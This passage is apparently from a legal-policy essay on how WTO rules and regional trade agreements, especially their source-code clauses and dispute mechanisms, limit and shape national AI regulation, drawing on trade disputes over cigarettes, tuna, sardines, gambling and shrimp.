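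Classification as a good or a service matters because governments promised much less about services. GATT forbids import bans on any good unless an exception applies. GATS requires a country to open its market to foreign suppliers only in the sectors and on the terms it has listed. The WTO counts 141 such lists, with the EU's counted as one. Of these, 84 include computer services, but only 53 cover the whole sector. The governments with the other 57 lists have not promised to admit foreign computer services, so they can keep out an online model more freely than a robot. They must still treat suppliers from different WTO members alike, with few exceptions.

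Governments have been able to avoid saying whether AI is a good when reporting their AI rules to the WTO. According to *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024), the EU filed its AI Act under a code for information technology, while Kenya filed a code of practice for AI under electrical machinery.

### Clove cigarettes and tuna

In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes flavoured with clove, strawberry or chocolate, but not menthol cigarettes (Tobacco Control Laws' *Indonesia v. United States*). Indonesia exported clove cigarettes, while American factories made most of the menthol cigarettes sold in the United States. Indonesia complained that the law discriminated against its product.

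The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from the panels that first decide disputes, agreed in 2012. It relied on a finding that young people saw the two flavours as similar when starting to smoke. ASIL's *The WTO Appellate Body Outlaws Discrimination in U.S. Flavored Cigarette Ban* explains that the TBT Agreement allows a rule to hurt imports, provided the harm "stems exclusively from legitimate regulatory distinctions". The United States argued that a menthol ban would cause withdrawal symptoms and smuggling. The Appellate Body wasn't persuaded, because menthol smokers could still buy ordinary cigarettes.

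Suppose a country requires safety tests for every model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, and its only domestic developer stays just below that figure. The threshold isn't unlawful just because it affects only foreign developers, but the government would have to show that it separates dangerous models from safer ones. A complaining country could cite Ball and Ramakrishnan's point that a small model can outperform much larger ones.

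A dispute over tuna shows that a rule must also match the risk in each place. American law let companies label tuna "dolphin-safe" only if it met certain conditions. Mexican fishers often found tuna in the eastern tropical Pacific by chasing the dolphins that swam above them, so they couldn't use the label. Crowley and Howse's *Tuna–Dolphin II* describes Mexico's complaint that the labeling rules limited its sales and that the United States monitored fishing strictly in that region but not elsewhere.

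The Appellate Body ruled for Mexico in 2012 because the American rules did too little about dolphins killed by other methods in other oceans. The United States changed the rules, but according to ASIL, the Appellate Body found in 2015 that they still put Mexican tuna at a disadvantage. The United States then extended stricter checks to other risky fisheries and won in 2018, without ever having to give the label to tuna caught by chasing dolphins.

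A country that loses a discrimination case can comply by applying the same requirement to everyone else. For example, if it required outside audits only for Chinese models, citing the risk of cyberattacks, it could extend the audits to all models with similar abilities.

### No more restriction than necessary

The TBT Agreement also bars technical regulations that restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim. It lists national security, health and safety, the environment and the prevention of deception as examples, but other aims can qualify.

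Mexico used this test against the tuna label too. It proposed that the United States also accept the label of an international dolphin programme, which allowed fishers to chase dolphins if observers saw none killed or seriously injured. The Appellate Body rejected this alternative because the chase could harm dolphins in ways that observers didn't see. To win on this point, a complaining country must propose an alternative that restricts trade less and protects just as well.

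For AI, the legality of a demand depends largely on what inspectors need. Suppose a country requires the example developer to hand over a copy of its weights before selling a robot that contains the model. If inspectors could learn as much by testing the model on the developer's servers, the demand is probably unlawful, since a copy might leak. The country has a better case if the developer could swap in a different model before each inspection.

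The TBT Agreement also obliges governments to drop or loosen a regulation when changed circumstances allow a less restrictive one. Governments may therefore need to regularly revise a threshold based on computing power, both to comply with the agreement and for safety.

### Sardines, and the duty to give notice

European law once allowed only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, to be sold as "sardines". According to *European Communities-Trade Description of Sardines*, Peru exported a related fish, *Sardinops sagax*, which an international food standard allowed companies to sell as a kind of sardine. Peru won its WTO case against the European rule in 2002. USTR's *Trade Description of Sardines* reports that the Appellate Body found that the EU had not based its law on the standard. It also required Peru to show that the standard could achieve Europe's aims. According to InforMEA, Peru met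 that burden because nobody had established that most consumers in most member states associated "sardines" only with the European fish.

A country might bring a similar complaint over the European Commission's refusal to accept ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, as sufficient for Article 17 of the AI Act. That country would have to show that the standard could protect the public as the Act intends. The Commission could argue that the standard and the Act define risk differently. This defence is stronger than the EU's in the sardines dispute because it doesn't depend on what shoppers think.

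Under the TBT Agreement, a regulation that follows an international standard is presumed to create no unnecessary obstacle to trade, if it pursues an aim the agreement names. Da Fonseca Azevedo thinks the AI Act might benefit from this presumption, depending on how the EU uses standards. But the EU also wants the Act to protect fundamental rights, which the agreement doesn't name, so the presumption might cover only part of the law. General principles for AI may not count as standards. In a case about plain cigarette packets, a WTO panel refused to treat guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty as an international standard.

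Governments must also notify the WTO of a draft technical regulation if it may significantly affect trade and doesn't follow an international standard. Other members can then comment while changes are still possible. Third World Network reports that the panel in the clove case found the United States in breach of this rule and of the rule on leaving time before a measure takes effect. An urgent problem would have allowed the United States to act faster, but the panel had no evidence of one. A government that discovers a model helping people make a pathogen could act at once and notify the WTO afterwards.

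GATS has no comparable duty to notify draft rules. The WTO reports that scholars worry governments may therefore not notify rules that apply only to AI services. Some of those scholars want a similar notification system for services, which would especially help with models offered online.

### Gambling, shrimp and the general exceptions

A government can invoke the general exceptions to defend a measure that would otherwise breach its GATT or GATS obligations. These exceptions cover measures necessary to protect public morals or human life or health, among other aims. The measure must also not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or be a disguised restriction on trade. Separate exceptions cover essential security interests.

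Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with an online betting industry, challenged American laws against remote gambling. The United States had promised to open its market for "other recreational services", and in 2005 the Appellate Body read that promise to include gambling. It ruled that a complete ban broke the promise because it amounted to a quota of zero.

The United States replied that it was protecting public morals from threats such as organised crime and under-age betting. The Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary for this. But the United States lost part of its defence because it couldn't show that it applied the ban equally to American companies. A federal statute appeared to let them take remote bets on horse races.

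*Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* (Lachmann 2025) traces the principle of technological neutrality to the panel's report in this case. Under this principle, a promise about a service generally applies whatever technology delivers it. A country that promised in the 1990s to admit foreign data-processing services may therefore have promised to admit chatbots too, though nobody had them in mind at the time.

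Public morals can cover a wide range of policy aims. The WTO describes a dispute in which adjudicators accepted that a programme for closing the digital divide was designed to protect public morals. The government still lost, because it hadn't shown that the parts of the programme that broke trade rules were necessary for that aim. An AI law might likewise have an acceptable purpose but fail because the government can't show that the parts that break trade rules are necessary.

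The closest precedent for judging a foreign government's oversight is a WTO case that India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand brought against a United States ban on shrimp imports. The ban applied to shrimp from countries that the United States hadn't certified as protecting sea turtles. To be certified, most countries had to make their fishers use nets with a trapdoor through which turtles could escape.

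In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the aim, which fell under an exception for conserving natural resources, but rejected how the United States had pursued it. American officials had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as the American one, whatever their circumstances. They had also refused shrimp caught with the approved nets if it came from an uncertified country. And they had negotiated seriously with some countries but not with those that complained.

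The United States then agreed to accept programmes "comparable in effectiveness" to its own. Malaysia challenged the revised policy and lost in 2001. A country may therefore make imports depend on another government's rules, as proposals to certify national systems of AI oversight would do.

### A ban on models from unsupervised countries

A country might block the example developer's online model because the developer's home state has no safety oversight of AI, but still let developers from countries with oversight sell there.

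If the model is a service, the first thing to check is the country's GATS list. If it promised full access for foreign computer services, the gambling case suggests that the ban breaks that promise. If it promised nothing, the developer's home state can still complain that the country treats it worse than other WTO members. Either way, the government will probably need one of the exceptions. Its argument has four premises:

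1. The model could seriously harm people in the country.
2. Oversight in the developer's home state would reduce that danger.
3. No less restrictive measure would protect people as well.
4. The country applies the condition fairly, including to its own developers.

The evidence for serious harm would depend on the model. A finding that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen would bring the measure within the exception for human life and health, but general unease about AI would not. A country can invoke the "public order" exception only when there is a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. A threat of attacks on hospitals or power grids might qualify.

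The government could probably show that oversight in a developer's home country helps. A regulator there can inspect servers, question staff and order repairs, which the importing country can't easily do from abroad. But if the ban checks only whether the home country has a statute, it may admit badly supervised models and exclude careful developers. The government would need to look at how other countries supervise AI in practice.

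The most doubtful claim is that nothing less than a ban would work. The example developer could offer to let independent auditors test its model, inspect its security and approve each major update. If this would protect people as effectively as supervision by the developer's home state, the ban restricts trade more than necessary. The government might answer that an auditor can't compel a developer to withdraw a dangerous model and may depend on the developer for its fees. The government would then have to explain why a licence couldn't include the power to order a withdrawal, and require a local representative and a large security deposit.

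Many versions of the ban would fail the fairness condition. The government would repeat the American mistake over horse racing if it left its own developers free of oversight. It would repeat the mistake over shrimp if it required other countries to copy its AI law, or if it gave a careful company no chance to qualify because the company's home country doesn't supervise AI developers.

A dispute about Argentina came close to this situation. Argentina treated service suppliers more harshly if their home countries did not exchange tax information. A WTO panel objected that Argentina had also given favourable treatment to countries that had only begun to negotiate an exchange. In 2016 the Appellate Body overturned the panel's ruling because the panel hadn't properly established that the suppliers were alike. Argentina kept its measures, and the Appellate Body did not decide whether how a supplier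 is regulated at home can make it different enough to justify different treatment.

The ban as described would probably fail a WTO challenge. The country would have a much better case if it accepted any regulatory system as effective as its own, let developers in countries without such a system apply for approval individually, and held its own companies to the same level of safety.

### Rules about training

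A country might prefer to regulate how a developer trained its model. For a robot, the TBT Agreement might apply to such a rule, because it covers product characteristics and "their related processes and production methods". In a case about seal products, da Fonseca Azevedo explains, the Appellate Body required a sufficient connection between a production method and the product's characteristics. The Appellate Body didn't say exactly how close the connection must be.

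Some training rules meet that test more easily than others:

| Requirement for the developer | Connection with the finished model |
|---|---|
| Remove instructions for making pathogens from the training data | Close, because it changes what the model can do |
| Test for dangerous abilities during training | Indirect, because it depends on what the developer does with the results |
| Guard the weights against theft | Weak, because a stolen model behaves like the original |
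| Protect employees who report dangers | Weak, though it may bring faults to light |

WTO law still covers a rule that has only a weak connection to the product. If a country bans robots whose developers break such a rule, GATT applies, and the government needs an exception to justify the ban. The shrimp case helps the government, because the Appellate Body allowed the United States to make shrimp imports depend on how fishers had caught the shrimp, even though a net with a trapdoor leaves no trace in them.

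Training also affects the finished product much more than a fishing net affects the catch. Two models may give identical answers in a test even though one developer removed dangerous material and the other only trained its model to refuse questions about it. Someone might later undo the refusals, and a test of ordinary behaviour would not reveal this difference, so the importing country can reasonably care which method the developer used. But a rule prescribing one training method may be too restrictive if the developer can prove in some other way that the dangerous ability is gone.

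GATS covers measures that affect trade in services, with no test based on product characteristics, and it compares suppliers as well as their services. A government may therefore find it easier to argue that a careful developer and a careless one are different suppliers, even if their models look alike to customers. The WTO has never decided such a case about AI.

It is less clear whether a country could use its market to regulate a model that its developer uses only for research. In the shrimp case, the Appellate Body noted that the turtles migrated through American waters, and left open whether a country could protect something wholly outside its territory. A government could argue that a research model can cause harm across borders even if it runs on servers abroad, since OpenAI's internal model had a large role in the attack on Hugging Face. This argument is plausible but untested, and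 it would be weaker if the developer's public product was safe and had no connection with the research model.

### What happened when governments notified AI rules

The EU notified the WTO of its draft AI Act in November 2021. From March 2022 until June 2023, China raised concerns about it in the committee that oversees the TBT Agreement. China thought the definition of an AI system was too broad and wanted the EU to drop regulators' access to source code, a power that some trade deals now restrict. It later questioned the conformity assessment procedures and the size of the penalties.

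The EU replied that its definition drew on the one used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It added that regulators could see source code only after making a reasoned request, and that the penalties followed the model of existing EU laws. Lachmann finds that the adopted definition stayed broad, and concludes that the EU explained its law to others but adopted little from them.

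According to the WTO, Kenya's AI code of practice, notified in April 2024, was the first AI-specific measure notified by a developing country. Countries notify broader digital rules more often. Da Fonseca Azevedo counted about 500 notified measures on digital products (including software used as a medical device) and 51 formal concerns about such measures up to July 2024. The counts are approximate because she sorted keyword search results by hand.

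The secretariat presents the committee as a place to settle disagreements early. It reports that members had notified about 56,000 measures of all kinds since 1995 and raised about 830 concerns, while adjudicators had ruled on technical barriers in only 11 disputes. These numbers don't show that the discussions prevented disputes, since most of the measures may never have troubled any member. Lachmann notes that by late 2025 members had formally recorded only 12 of 886 concerns as resolved and 13 as partly resolved. Most of the others have no recorded status, so the number of settlements is unknown.

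Lachmann's study covers 47 digital trade concerns. China, the EU or the United States took part in all but one. None of the 47 has become a formal dispute. Members had raised China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times since 2017, often repeating earlier statements. Governments seem willing to clarify technical details but rarely give up laws they regard as important to national security or prestige. Repeating a complaint still has some use, because the other government has to keep defending its law in front of its trading partners.

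### Enforcement without an appeal court

A formal dispute could now also end without a binding ruling. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal "into the void", as trade lawyers call it, and the panel's ruling then never becomes binding because nobody can decide the appeal.

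The EU, China and some other WTO members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. In July 2025, arbitrators under this agreement ruled for the EU in a dispute with China over patent lawsuits. China could therefore get a final ruling on the AI Act. The United States has not joined, so the loser of a dispute between it and China could block the result.

Even a binding ruling can't force a country to admit a model. The winner may eventually receive permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Antigua asked to retaliate against about $3.4 billion of American trade a year. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it $21 million a year, which it could collect by suspending protection for American intellectual property. The sum was too small to make the United States open its gambling market. After the ruling on clove cigarettes, the United States kept its exemption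 for menthol and settled with Indonesia in 2014 by offering other trade assurances.

Cases also take a long time. The tuna case lasted roughly ten years, from Mexico's first request for talks to the final American victory. The example developer might replace its model many times in that period, and WTO remedies wouldn't compensate it for lost sales. A government that bans a foreign model is therefore unlikely to lose a case quickly. It has more reason to worry that a large trading partner will skip the WTO and threaten tariffs.

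## How do trade deals limit AI regulation?

WTO law lets governments make further commitments to each other, and in regional and bilateral deals many have promised not to demand the source code of foreign software. Source code is the text programmers write, which shows step by step what a program does. The earliest of these clauses are older than ChatGPT, but they now affect what AI regulators may inspect. Since 2025 the United States has also used tariffs to get trading partners to accept much broader limits on their digital rules.

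Software companies have good reasons to want a source-code clause. Without one, a government might admit a foreign program only if the seller gives its code to a ministry, and an official might then pass the code to a local competitor. The demand can also be a disguised form of protectionism, meant to make foreign companies stop selling there. Reuters' *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026) reports that an American association whose members include Apple and Amazon Web Services urged US trade officials in October 2025 to resist "efforts by China and others to mandate source code disclosure".

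The danger grows with the number of copies. If 20 governments each held a copy of a program, and each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

or 18 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why a company might accept one careful regulator and still object to a general practice. The argument works less well against a regulator that reads the code on the company's own premises and takes no copy away.

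Critics worry that trade clauses protecting source code could hinder legitimate regulation. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) argues that authorities need source code for essential checks on AI systems, including audits. It recommends rewriting trade agreements so that regulators can carry out these checks while companies keep their secrets.

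### How the clause has changed

Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries that took effect in 2018, is an influential early limit on government access to source code. It bars members from requiring such access as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software from another member. It covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. It doesn't mention algorithms or expressly give regulators a right to inspect source code.

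The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020, protects source code without the earlier limit to mass-market software (International Trade Administration, *Chapter 19 Digital Trade*, 2023). It also protects "an algorithm expressed in that source code", and defines an algorithm as a sequence of steps for solving a problem or getting a result. However, Article 19.16 lets a regulator or court demand the code for a "specific" investigation, inspection, examination, court case or act of enforcement, as long as it keeps the code from leaking.

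The EU's recent agreements restrict regulators less. The EU's *Agreement on digital trade* with Singapore, in force since February 2026, lets authorities require access "either prior to or following" a sale to check compliance with laws that pursue legitimate public aims. A footnote lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among those aims. The EU's agreement with Australia, reproduced in the World Trade Institute's *Australia* (2026), allows access "at any time" for purposes such as inspection and mentions laws against bias.

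India's trade deal with the UK includes a rule that nobody can make software owners transfer or disclose source code, according to the UK government's *UK-India CETA Chapter 12 Digital Trade*. *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* (Kushe, 2026) explains that two footnotes to Article 12.15 soften this rule. Under the first, the protection covers an algorithm inside source code but not a description of it in other documents, so India can still ask a British developer to explain its model in writing. The second recognises "algorithmic accountability" and allows authorities to make companies preserve their code and produce it for investigations and inspections.

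Kushe thinks India did worse in its agreement with the EU. She argues that the exceptions in Article 9.9 are "reactive by design", so that India could look at code only once a case was under way. The published wording doesn't support this. Authorities can still require source code "as a condition for" sale when they need it for an inspection or examination, according to *Chapter 9 Digital Trade* (2026), published by India's Department of Commerce. That covers checks before a product reaches the market. Kushe also fears that companies will claim protection for algorithms in any form because the article doesn't mention them. The more natural reading is that an article about source code protects only source code.

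Her point about records is stronger. An auditor needs logs of what a system did as well as its code, and the chapter doesn't require companies to keep them. But India could require this itself, because Article 9.9 doesn't restrict demands for logs. Negotiations ended on 27 January 2026, but the published chapters may still be modified before signature, according to the European Commission's *EU-India Free Trade Agreement*.

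### Auditing a lending model every year

A foreign company might sell banks a model for scoring loan applicants. The local regulator might want to read the model's source code before any bank uses it, and again every year, even if nobody has complained.

| Agreement | Does the ban mention algorithms? | May the regulator read code before sale? | May it do so every year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | No | Only if the software isn't mass-market, or under an exception | Same answer |
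| USMCA | Yes, if expressed in source code | Arguable | Arguable |
| India–UK | Yes, in code but not in documents | Arguable | Arguable |
| EU–Singapore | No | Yes | Yes |
| India–EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU–Australia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ten recent US agreements | No, but it covers "other proprietary knowledge" | Arguable | Arguable; easier in Malaysia |

Under the USMCA and the recent American agreements, whether a regulator can require access to source code depends on how the word "specific" is interpreted. A company could argue that an inspection is specific only if something prompted it, such as a complaint. The regulator could reply that naming a model, a date and a purpose is specific enough. The regulator's reading seems better, because the clause lists "inspection" and "examination" alongside "investigation", and bank examiners routinely visit banks they don't suspect of anything.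 Still, a law requiring every software company to send its code to a ministry each January would be hard to defend. A regulator would be safer opening a separate examination of each model and reading the code at the company's office.

Malaysia's agreement with the United States has an additional exception for "prudential" measures, which protect the soundness of banks and payment systems. This would cover an audit of whether a bank's credit model predicts defaults accurately, since a bank that misjudges its borrowers may fail. The exception fits less well for an audit of whether the model treats women or a minority unfairly, because a model can discriminate without endangering the bank.

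If a regulator loses the argument over "specific", its government could still invoke a general exception. The USMCA carries over some of these from WTO services law, including the one for public morals, but the government would have to show that reading the code was necessary.

That could be difficult, because much of an audit needs no code. The regulator could submit pairs of invented loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores. A source-code clause doesn't prevent this. Code matters more for behaviour that such a test might not trigger. Volkswagen, for example, used software that recognised official emissions tests.

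### Are model weights source code?

A simple lending model might add points for income and subtract them for missed payments, and anyone who can read its code can see how it reaches a decision. The code of a large neural network mostly combines very large tables of numbers, called weights, which determine what the model does. An inspector who read the code that runs the example developer's model would learn little about whether the model could help with a cyberattack. The training code would be more informative, since it might show which answers the developer rewarded.

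The USMCA doesn't define source code. Model weights are the result of training rather than instructions somebody wrote, and developers normally store them in separate files, so they don't look like source code or like an algorithm "expressed in" it. A developer could object that weights are part of the software and at least as secret as its source code. But on the ordinary meaning of the words, Article 19.16 protects a frontier model's source code and not its weights, which are more valuable and would be a thief's main target.

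The ten recent American agreements use wider wording, set out in *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta. The agreements bar the partner country from requiring American companies to give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there. Model weights probably count as a technology or as proprietary knowledge, but the exception for investigations covers only source code and algorithms expressed in it.

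Under these agreements, a regulator would want to argue that weights are source code, because the exception would then cover them. Otherwise, it may have no express right to demand them, even after a serious accident. Under the USMCA, the same regulator would want to argue that weights are not source code, so that the ban wouldn't apply. I doubt the negotiators intended either result.

The USMCA also limits where regulators can inspect AI models. Article 19.12 bars a member country from requiring companies from another member to keep their servers on its territory as a condition of doing business there. A Canadian inspector who wants to examine an American model may therefore have to travel to the United States or work through a remote connection. The EU's agreement with Singapore has a similar ban on forced local storage but allows exceptions for legitimate aims, again including safe AI.

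### The dispute over the North American pact

The USMCA was due for review in 2026, and the United States declined to renew it for a further term. The pact remains in force while the three governments hold annual reviews, so companies and their critics have a chance to change Article 19.16.

Reuters reports that CCIA told US trade officials in October 2025 that "forced disclosure of source code, algorithms, model weights and training data" threatened the cross-border supply of AI services. The separate mention of weights suggests that the industry doesn't assume existing clauses cover them. Protecting training data would be a larger addition. Depending on the wording, it could stop Canada or Mexico from copying the EU's rule that developers publish a summary of their training content.

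In *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), the American technology think tank ITIF credits the agreement's digital chapter with protecting intellectual property from forced disclosure and keeping data and digital products moving freely across North America. ITIF counts the exemption for government purchasing as one of the chapter's flaws. That exemption is useful for AI oversight because a public agency can ask to see a model's code before buying it, even where a regulator could not.

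Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wants the pact's source-code protections dropped when it is revised. On 22 July 2026, a day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, she wrote to the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, and accused large technology companies of using the pact to hide their algorithms from regulators. She also wants the revised agreement to give regulators access to key information about AI models without requiring a formal investigation.

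An earlier Canadian critique, the Monitor's *CUSMA 2026 reversing Big Tech's power grab*, similarly argues that Article 19.16 of the pact (called CUSMA in Canada) could impede all three countries' efforts to regulate AI. That is most plausible for Canada and Mexico, which import most of their frontier models. Article 19.16 protects only software owned by someone from another member country, so it has never stopped the US government or California from inspecting an American developer's code.

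Deleting the article would solve the problem Warren raises, but it would also remove the protection against governments that want to pass code to a local competitor. The wording in the EU's agreement with Singapore would be a better fix. It keeps the ban but lets regulators inspect code before and after a sale, which is most of what Warren asks for.

The dispute is unresolved. As of July 2026, ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* had found no detailed American or Mexican proposal for the digital chapter in published government documents. It listed a side letter on source code and model weights as one possible outcome.

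Article 19.17, in the same chapter, probably limits AI law less than it appears to. It stops governments from treating an online service as the author of its users' posts when deciding who is liable for harm, but it doesn't cover material the service helped create. A developer whose chatbot wrote dangerous medical advice would struggle to argue that the advice was someone else's content.

### Canada's second set of promises

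While that review continues, Canada has negotiated another digital agreement with the EU. The two announced on 30 October 2026 that talks had ended, less than eight months after they began (European Commission, *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement*, 2026). Digital Watch's *EU and Canada begin negotiations on a digital trade agreement* lists a ban on forced transfers of source code among the original aims. Kroet (2026), in *EU, Canada aiming to conclude digital trade agreement by Oct 29-30 summit*, reported that source code was still unresolved in August, as was a Canadian request for rules on financial data.

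Canada and the EU haven't published the text of their digital trade agreement. Geist (2026), in *Canada’s First Digital Trade Agreement*, expects it to follow the EU's agreement with Singapore. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* (2026) says Canada keeps its ability to regulate in areas such as cybersecurity, finance and national security. The list doesn't mention AI, but it isn't meant to be complete.

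If Geist is right, a Canadian regulator could inspect a French lending model before anyone used it, but might have to argue about what "specific" means before inspecting an American one. It would be sensible for Canada to write one inspection rule that satisfies both agreements, which in practice means designing it around the stricter American clause.

### Ten agreements on reciprocal trade

The second Trump administration has concluded what it calls agreements on reciprocal trade with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. The other governments accept commitments on many subjects, including digital rules, in exchange for better tariff terms. The source-code ban in these agreements restricts only the partner, not the United States. Two other kinds of commitment also matter for AI.

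All ten partners agree not to discriminate against American digital products, and nearly all extend this commitment to digital services. Suppose Argentina required safety tests above a training threshold that only American models reached. Argentina could defend the threshold at the WTO as a legitimate distinction based on risk. The digital clause in its reciprocal trade agreement has no comparable test for legitimate distinctions, and the agreement provides no panel to apply one. CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine* points out that the phrase "measures that discriminate" is vague enough to give Washington wide latitude in deciding what counts as a violation.

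Ecuador promised to avoid "new barriers that restrict U.S. services suppliers". This is broader than the promise made by most partners with a services clause, which was only that new barriers would treat American suppliers no worse than others. Read literally, Ecuador's promise could rule out a licence for online AI models even if Ecuadorian developers needed the same licence.

Eight of the ten partners, all except El Salvador and Guatemala, also promise to let in American goods without further conformity assessment, such as testing, if the goods meet the applicable American or international requirements. Bangladesh can insist on certificates from government or accredited laboratories, and Ecuador and Taiwan accept American standards only if they are aligned with international ones.

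For a plug or a radio, this avoids an unnecessary second test. A household robot that contains the example developer's model is a harder case, because US federal law requires no general safety test for the model. Indonesia might argue that checking the model therefore duplicates nothing. The United States could answer that Indonesia promised to admit complying goods with no *additional* assessment, even if no one in the United States had done an equivalent one. The American argument is closer to the wording of the promise. Indonesia could still act against the robot after sale if it proved dangerous, and the promise doesn't cover a model sold only online, because such a model doesn't count as a good.

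Some partners also promised to change particular laws. Bangladesh agreed to remove a rule that made online services hand over encryption keys. Malaysia agreed to stop requiring American social media and cloud companies to pay 6 per cent of their local revenue into a domestic fund. These promises have little to do with AI safety, but a future agreement could require a country to change an AI law in the same way.

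Each agreement takes effect only after both governments have completed their legal procedures and notified each other. Malaysia had signed an agreement with binding language, but it had not been shown to be in force by the time of CCIA's August survey, which records no exchange of notifications. The agreement takes effect 60 days after that exchange, or on another date the two governments agree. CCIA calls all ten agreements binding commitments, which describes the kind of promise they contain. CSIS addressed their legal status, reporting earlier in 2026 that Malaysia's agreement and the five others it examined were not yet in force.

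Malaysia's agreement also says that "Malaysia has the right to regulate in the public interest," a sentence CSIS could not find in the other agreements it studied. This might help a Malaysian AI law, but the United States decides what the sentence means, which limits how much it would help.

### Tariffs as a penalty

Under the reciprocal trade agreements, either side can decide for itself, without a tribunal, that the other has broken its promises. The complaining side should normally seek consultations first, and may then act under its own law, which for the United States usually means imposing tariffs.

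A tariff puts pressure on a government through industries that have nothing to do with AI. Take a country that sells the United States $20 billion of clothing and furniture a year. A tariff of 10 per cent would cost

$$0.10 \times \$20\ \text{billion} = \$2\ \text{billion}$$

a year if sales held up, divided between its exporters and their American customers. Few governments in that position would accept the bill for the right to inspect source code that they may not have the staff to read.

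In February 2026 the Supreme Court removed the quickest way to carry out this threat when it struck down the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law on national emergencies. The ruling also weakened at least one of the new agreements, the one with Bangladesh. It lets the United States restore the tariff rate in an April 2025 executive order if Bangladesh breaks its promises, but that order relied on the same law.

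CSIS notes that two older laws remain available. Section 232 allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. Section 301 lets the US Trade Representative investigate unfair foreign practices and retaliate against them. A Section 301 investigation takes time and has to identify the practice at fault, so it is a less convenient threat than an emergency tariff, but it could target a single AI law.

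So far US pressure has mainly targeted the regulation of large online platforms, not AI safety. The EU's Digital Markets Act makes the biggest platforms open parts of their services to competitors, and its Digital Services Act governs how platforms handle illegal and harmful content. In August 2025 Trump threatened more tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations. In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had helped to bring in the two acts, and on four other Europeans who led non-governmental groups that work against online hate or disinformation.

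Larger economies have mostly resisted US pressure. Brazil sent its congress a bill on digital markets in September 2025 and had not withdrawn it when CSIS wrote, despite a Section 301 investigation that covered digital trade. The European Commission has refused to negotiate over the two platform laws, although the EU agreed in August 2025 to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". Indonesia has the largest economy of the six countries whose signed agreements CSIS studied, and the six countries' combined digital markets are tiny compared with Europe's. A country with a small market gives up little by promising not to regulate foreign AI, and it has the most to lose from a tariff.

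### Did American pressure soften the AI Act?

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI in July 2026. The technical standards were already late, and European businesses had their own reasons to want more time, so the timing alone doesn't show that the US government was responsible.

Internal causes explain the EU's decision to delay some of its AI rules better than American pressure does, though pressure may have helped those in Brussels who already favoured a delay. The postponed rules also fall on European makers of medical devices and recruitment software. American frontier developers are most exposed to the chapter on general-purpose models. The Commission gained its power to fine them on schedule in August 2026, and within months it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. If the EU had been trying to satisfy Washington, it would probably have delayed that chapter first.

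Trade commitments could also have influenced how the EU's AI Act was drafted. The Act lets regulators see source code only after a reasoned request, which resembles the limits in trade agreements. This is weak evidence, since a legislature that wanted to protect trade secrets might have written the same rule without considering trade agreements. AI regulation may well have influenced trade agreements too. The EU's newer trade texts allow inspection before sale and mention trustworthy AI, which suggests that its negotiators wanted to allow laws like the AI Act.

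### Cooperation without obligation

Trade agreements can also encourage countries to regulate AI in compatible ways, though so far most of these provisions are unenforceable. Under the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, members agree to "endeavour" to promote frameworks for safe and responsible AI. Canada asked to join in 2022. A separate partnership between the EU and Singapore lists AI as an area for cooperation.

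In the most promising part of the EU–Singapore text, the two sides undertake to try to use arrangements for recognising each other's conformity assessments, including assessments of services in new areas of the digital economy. The provision doesn't mention AI, but if both sides came to trust the same test for dangerous capabilities, the example developer could take it once and use the result in both markets. Neither government has to agree to such a test, and a developer couldn't insist on one.

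A worldwide source-code clause once looked likely. *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations* describes the digital rules in those two agreements as the most detailed proposals then before a group of WTO members negotiating on electronic commerce. The Biden administration later withdrew American support for some of the proposals because it wanted to stay free to choose its own regulations. The group's July 2024 text has no source-code clause and covers less contentious matters, such as electronic signatures and online consumer protection, so any limits on a country's power to inspect AI come from its other agreements.

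## Can loss of market access make countries regulate AI?

Trade agreements can limit what a government may demand of AI developers, but governments can also use trade to push one another into regulating, by refusing a country's goods or services until it has adequate rules. Governments have done this to protect the ozone layer and to make aircraft and ships safer, and banks put similar pressure on countries with weak controls on money laundering. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using the same method for AI.

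### How the ozone treaty treated outsiders

Manufacturers once used CFCs, a family of cheap and stable chemicals, in refrigerators, aerosol cans and electronics factories. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation, and they do the same damage wherever anyone releases them. A country that kept making CFCs could have taken business from the countries that stopped and undone much of the benefit of their stopping.

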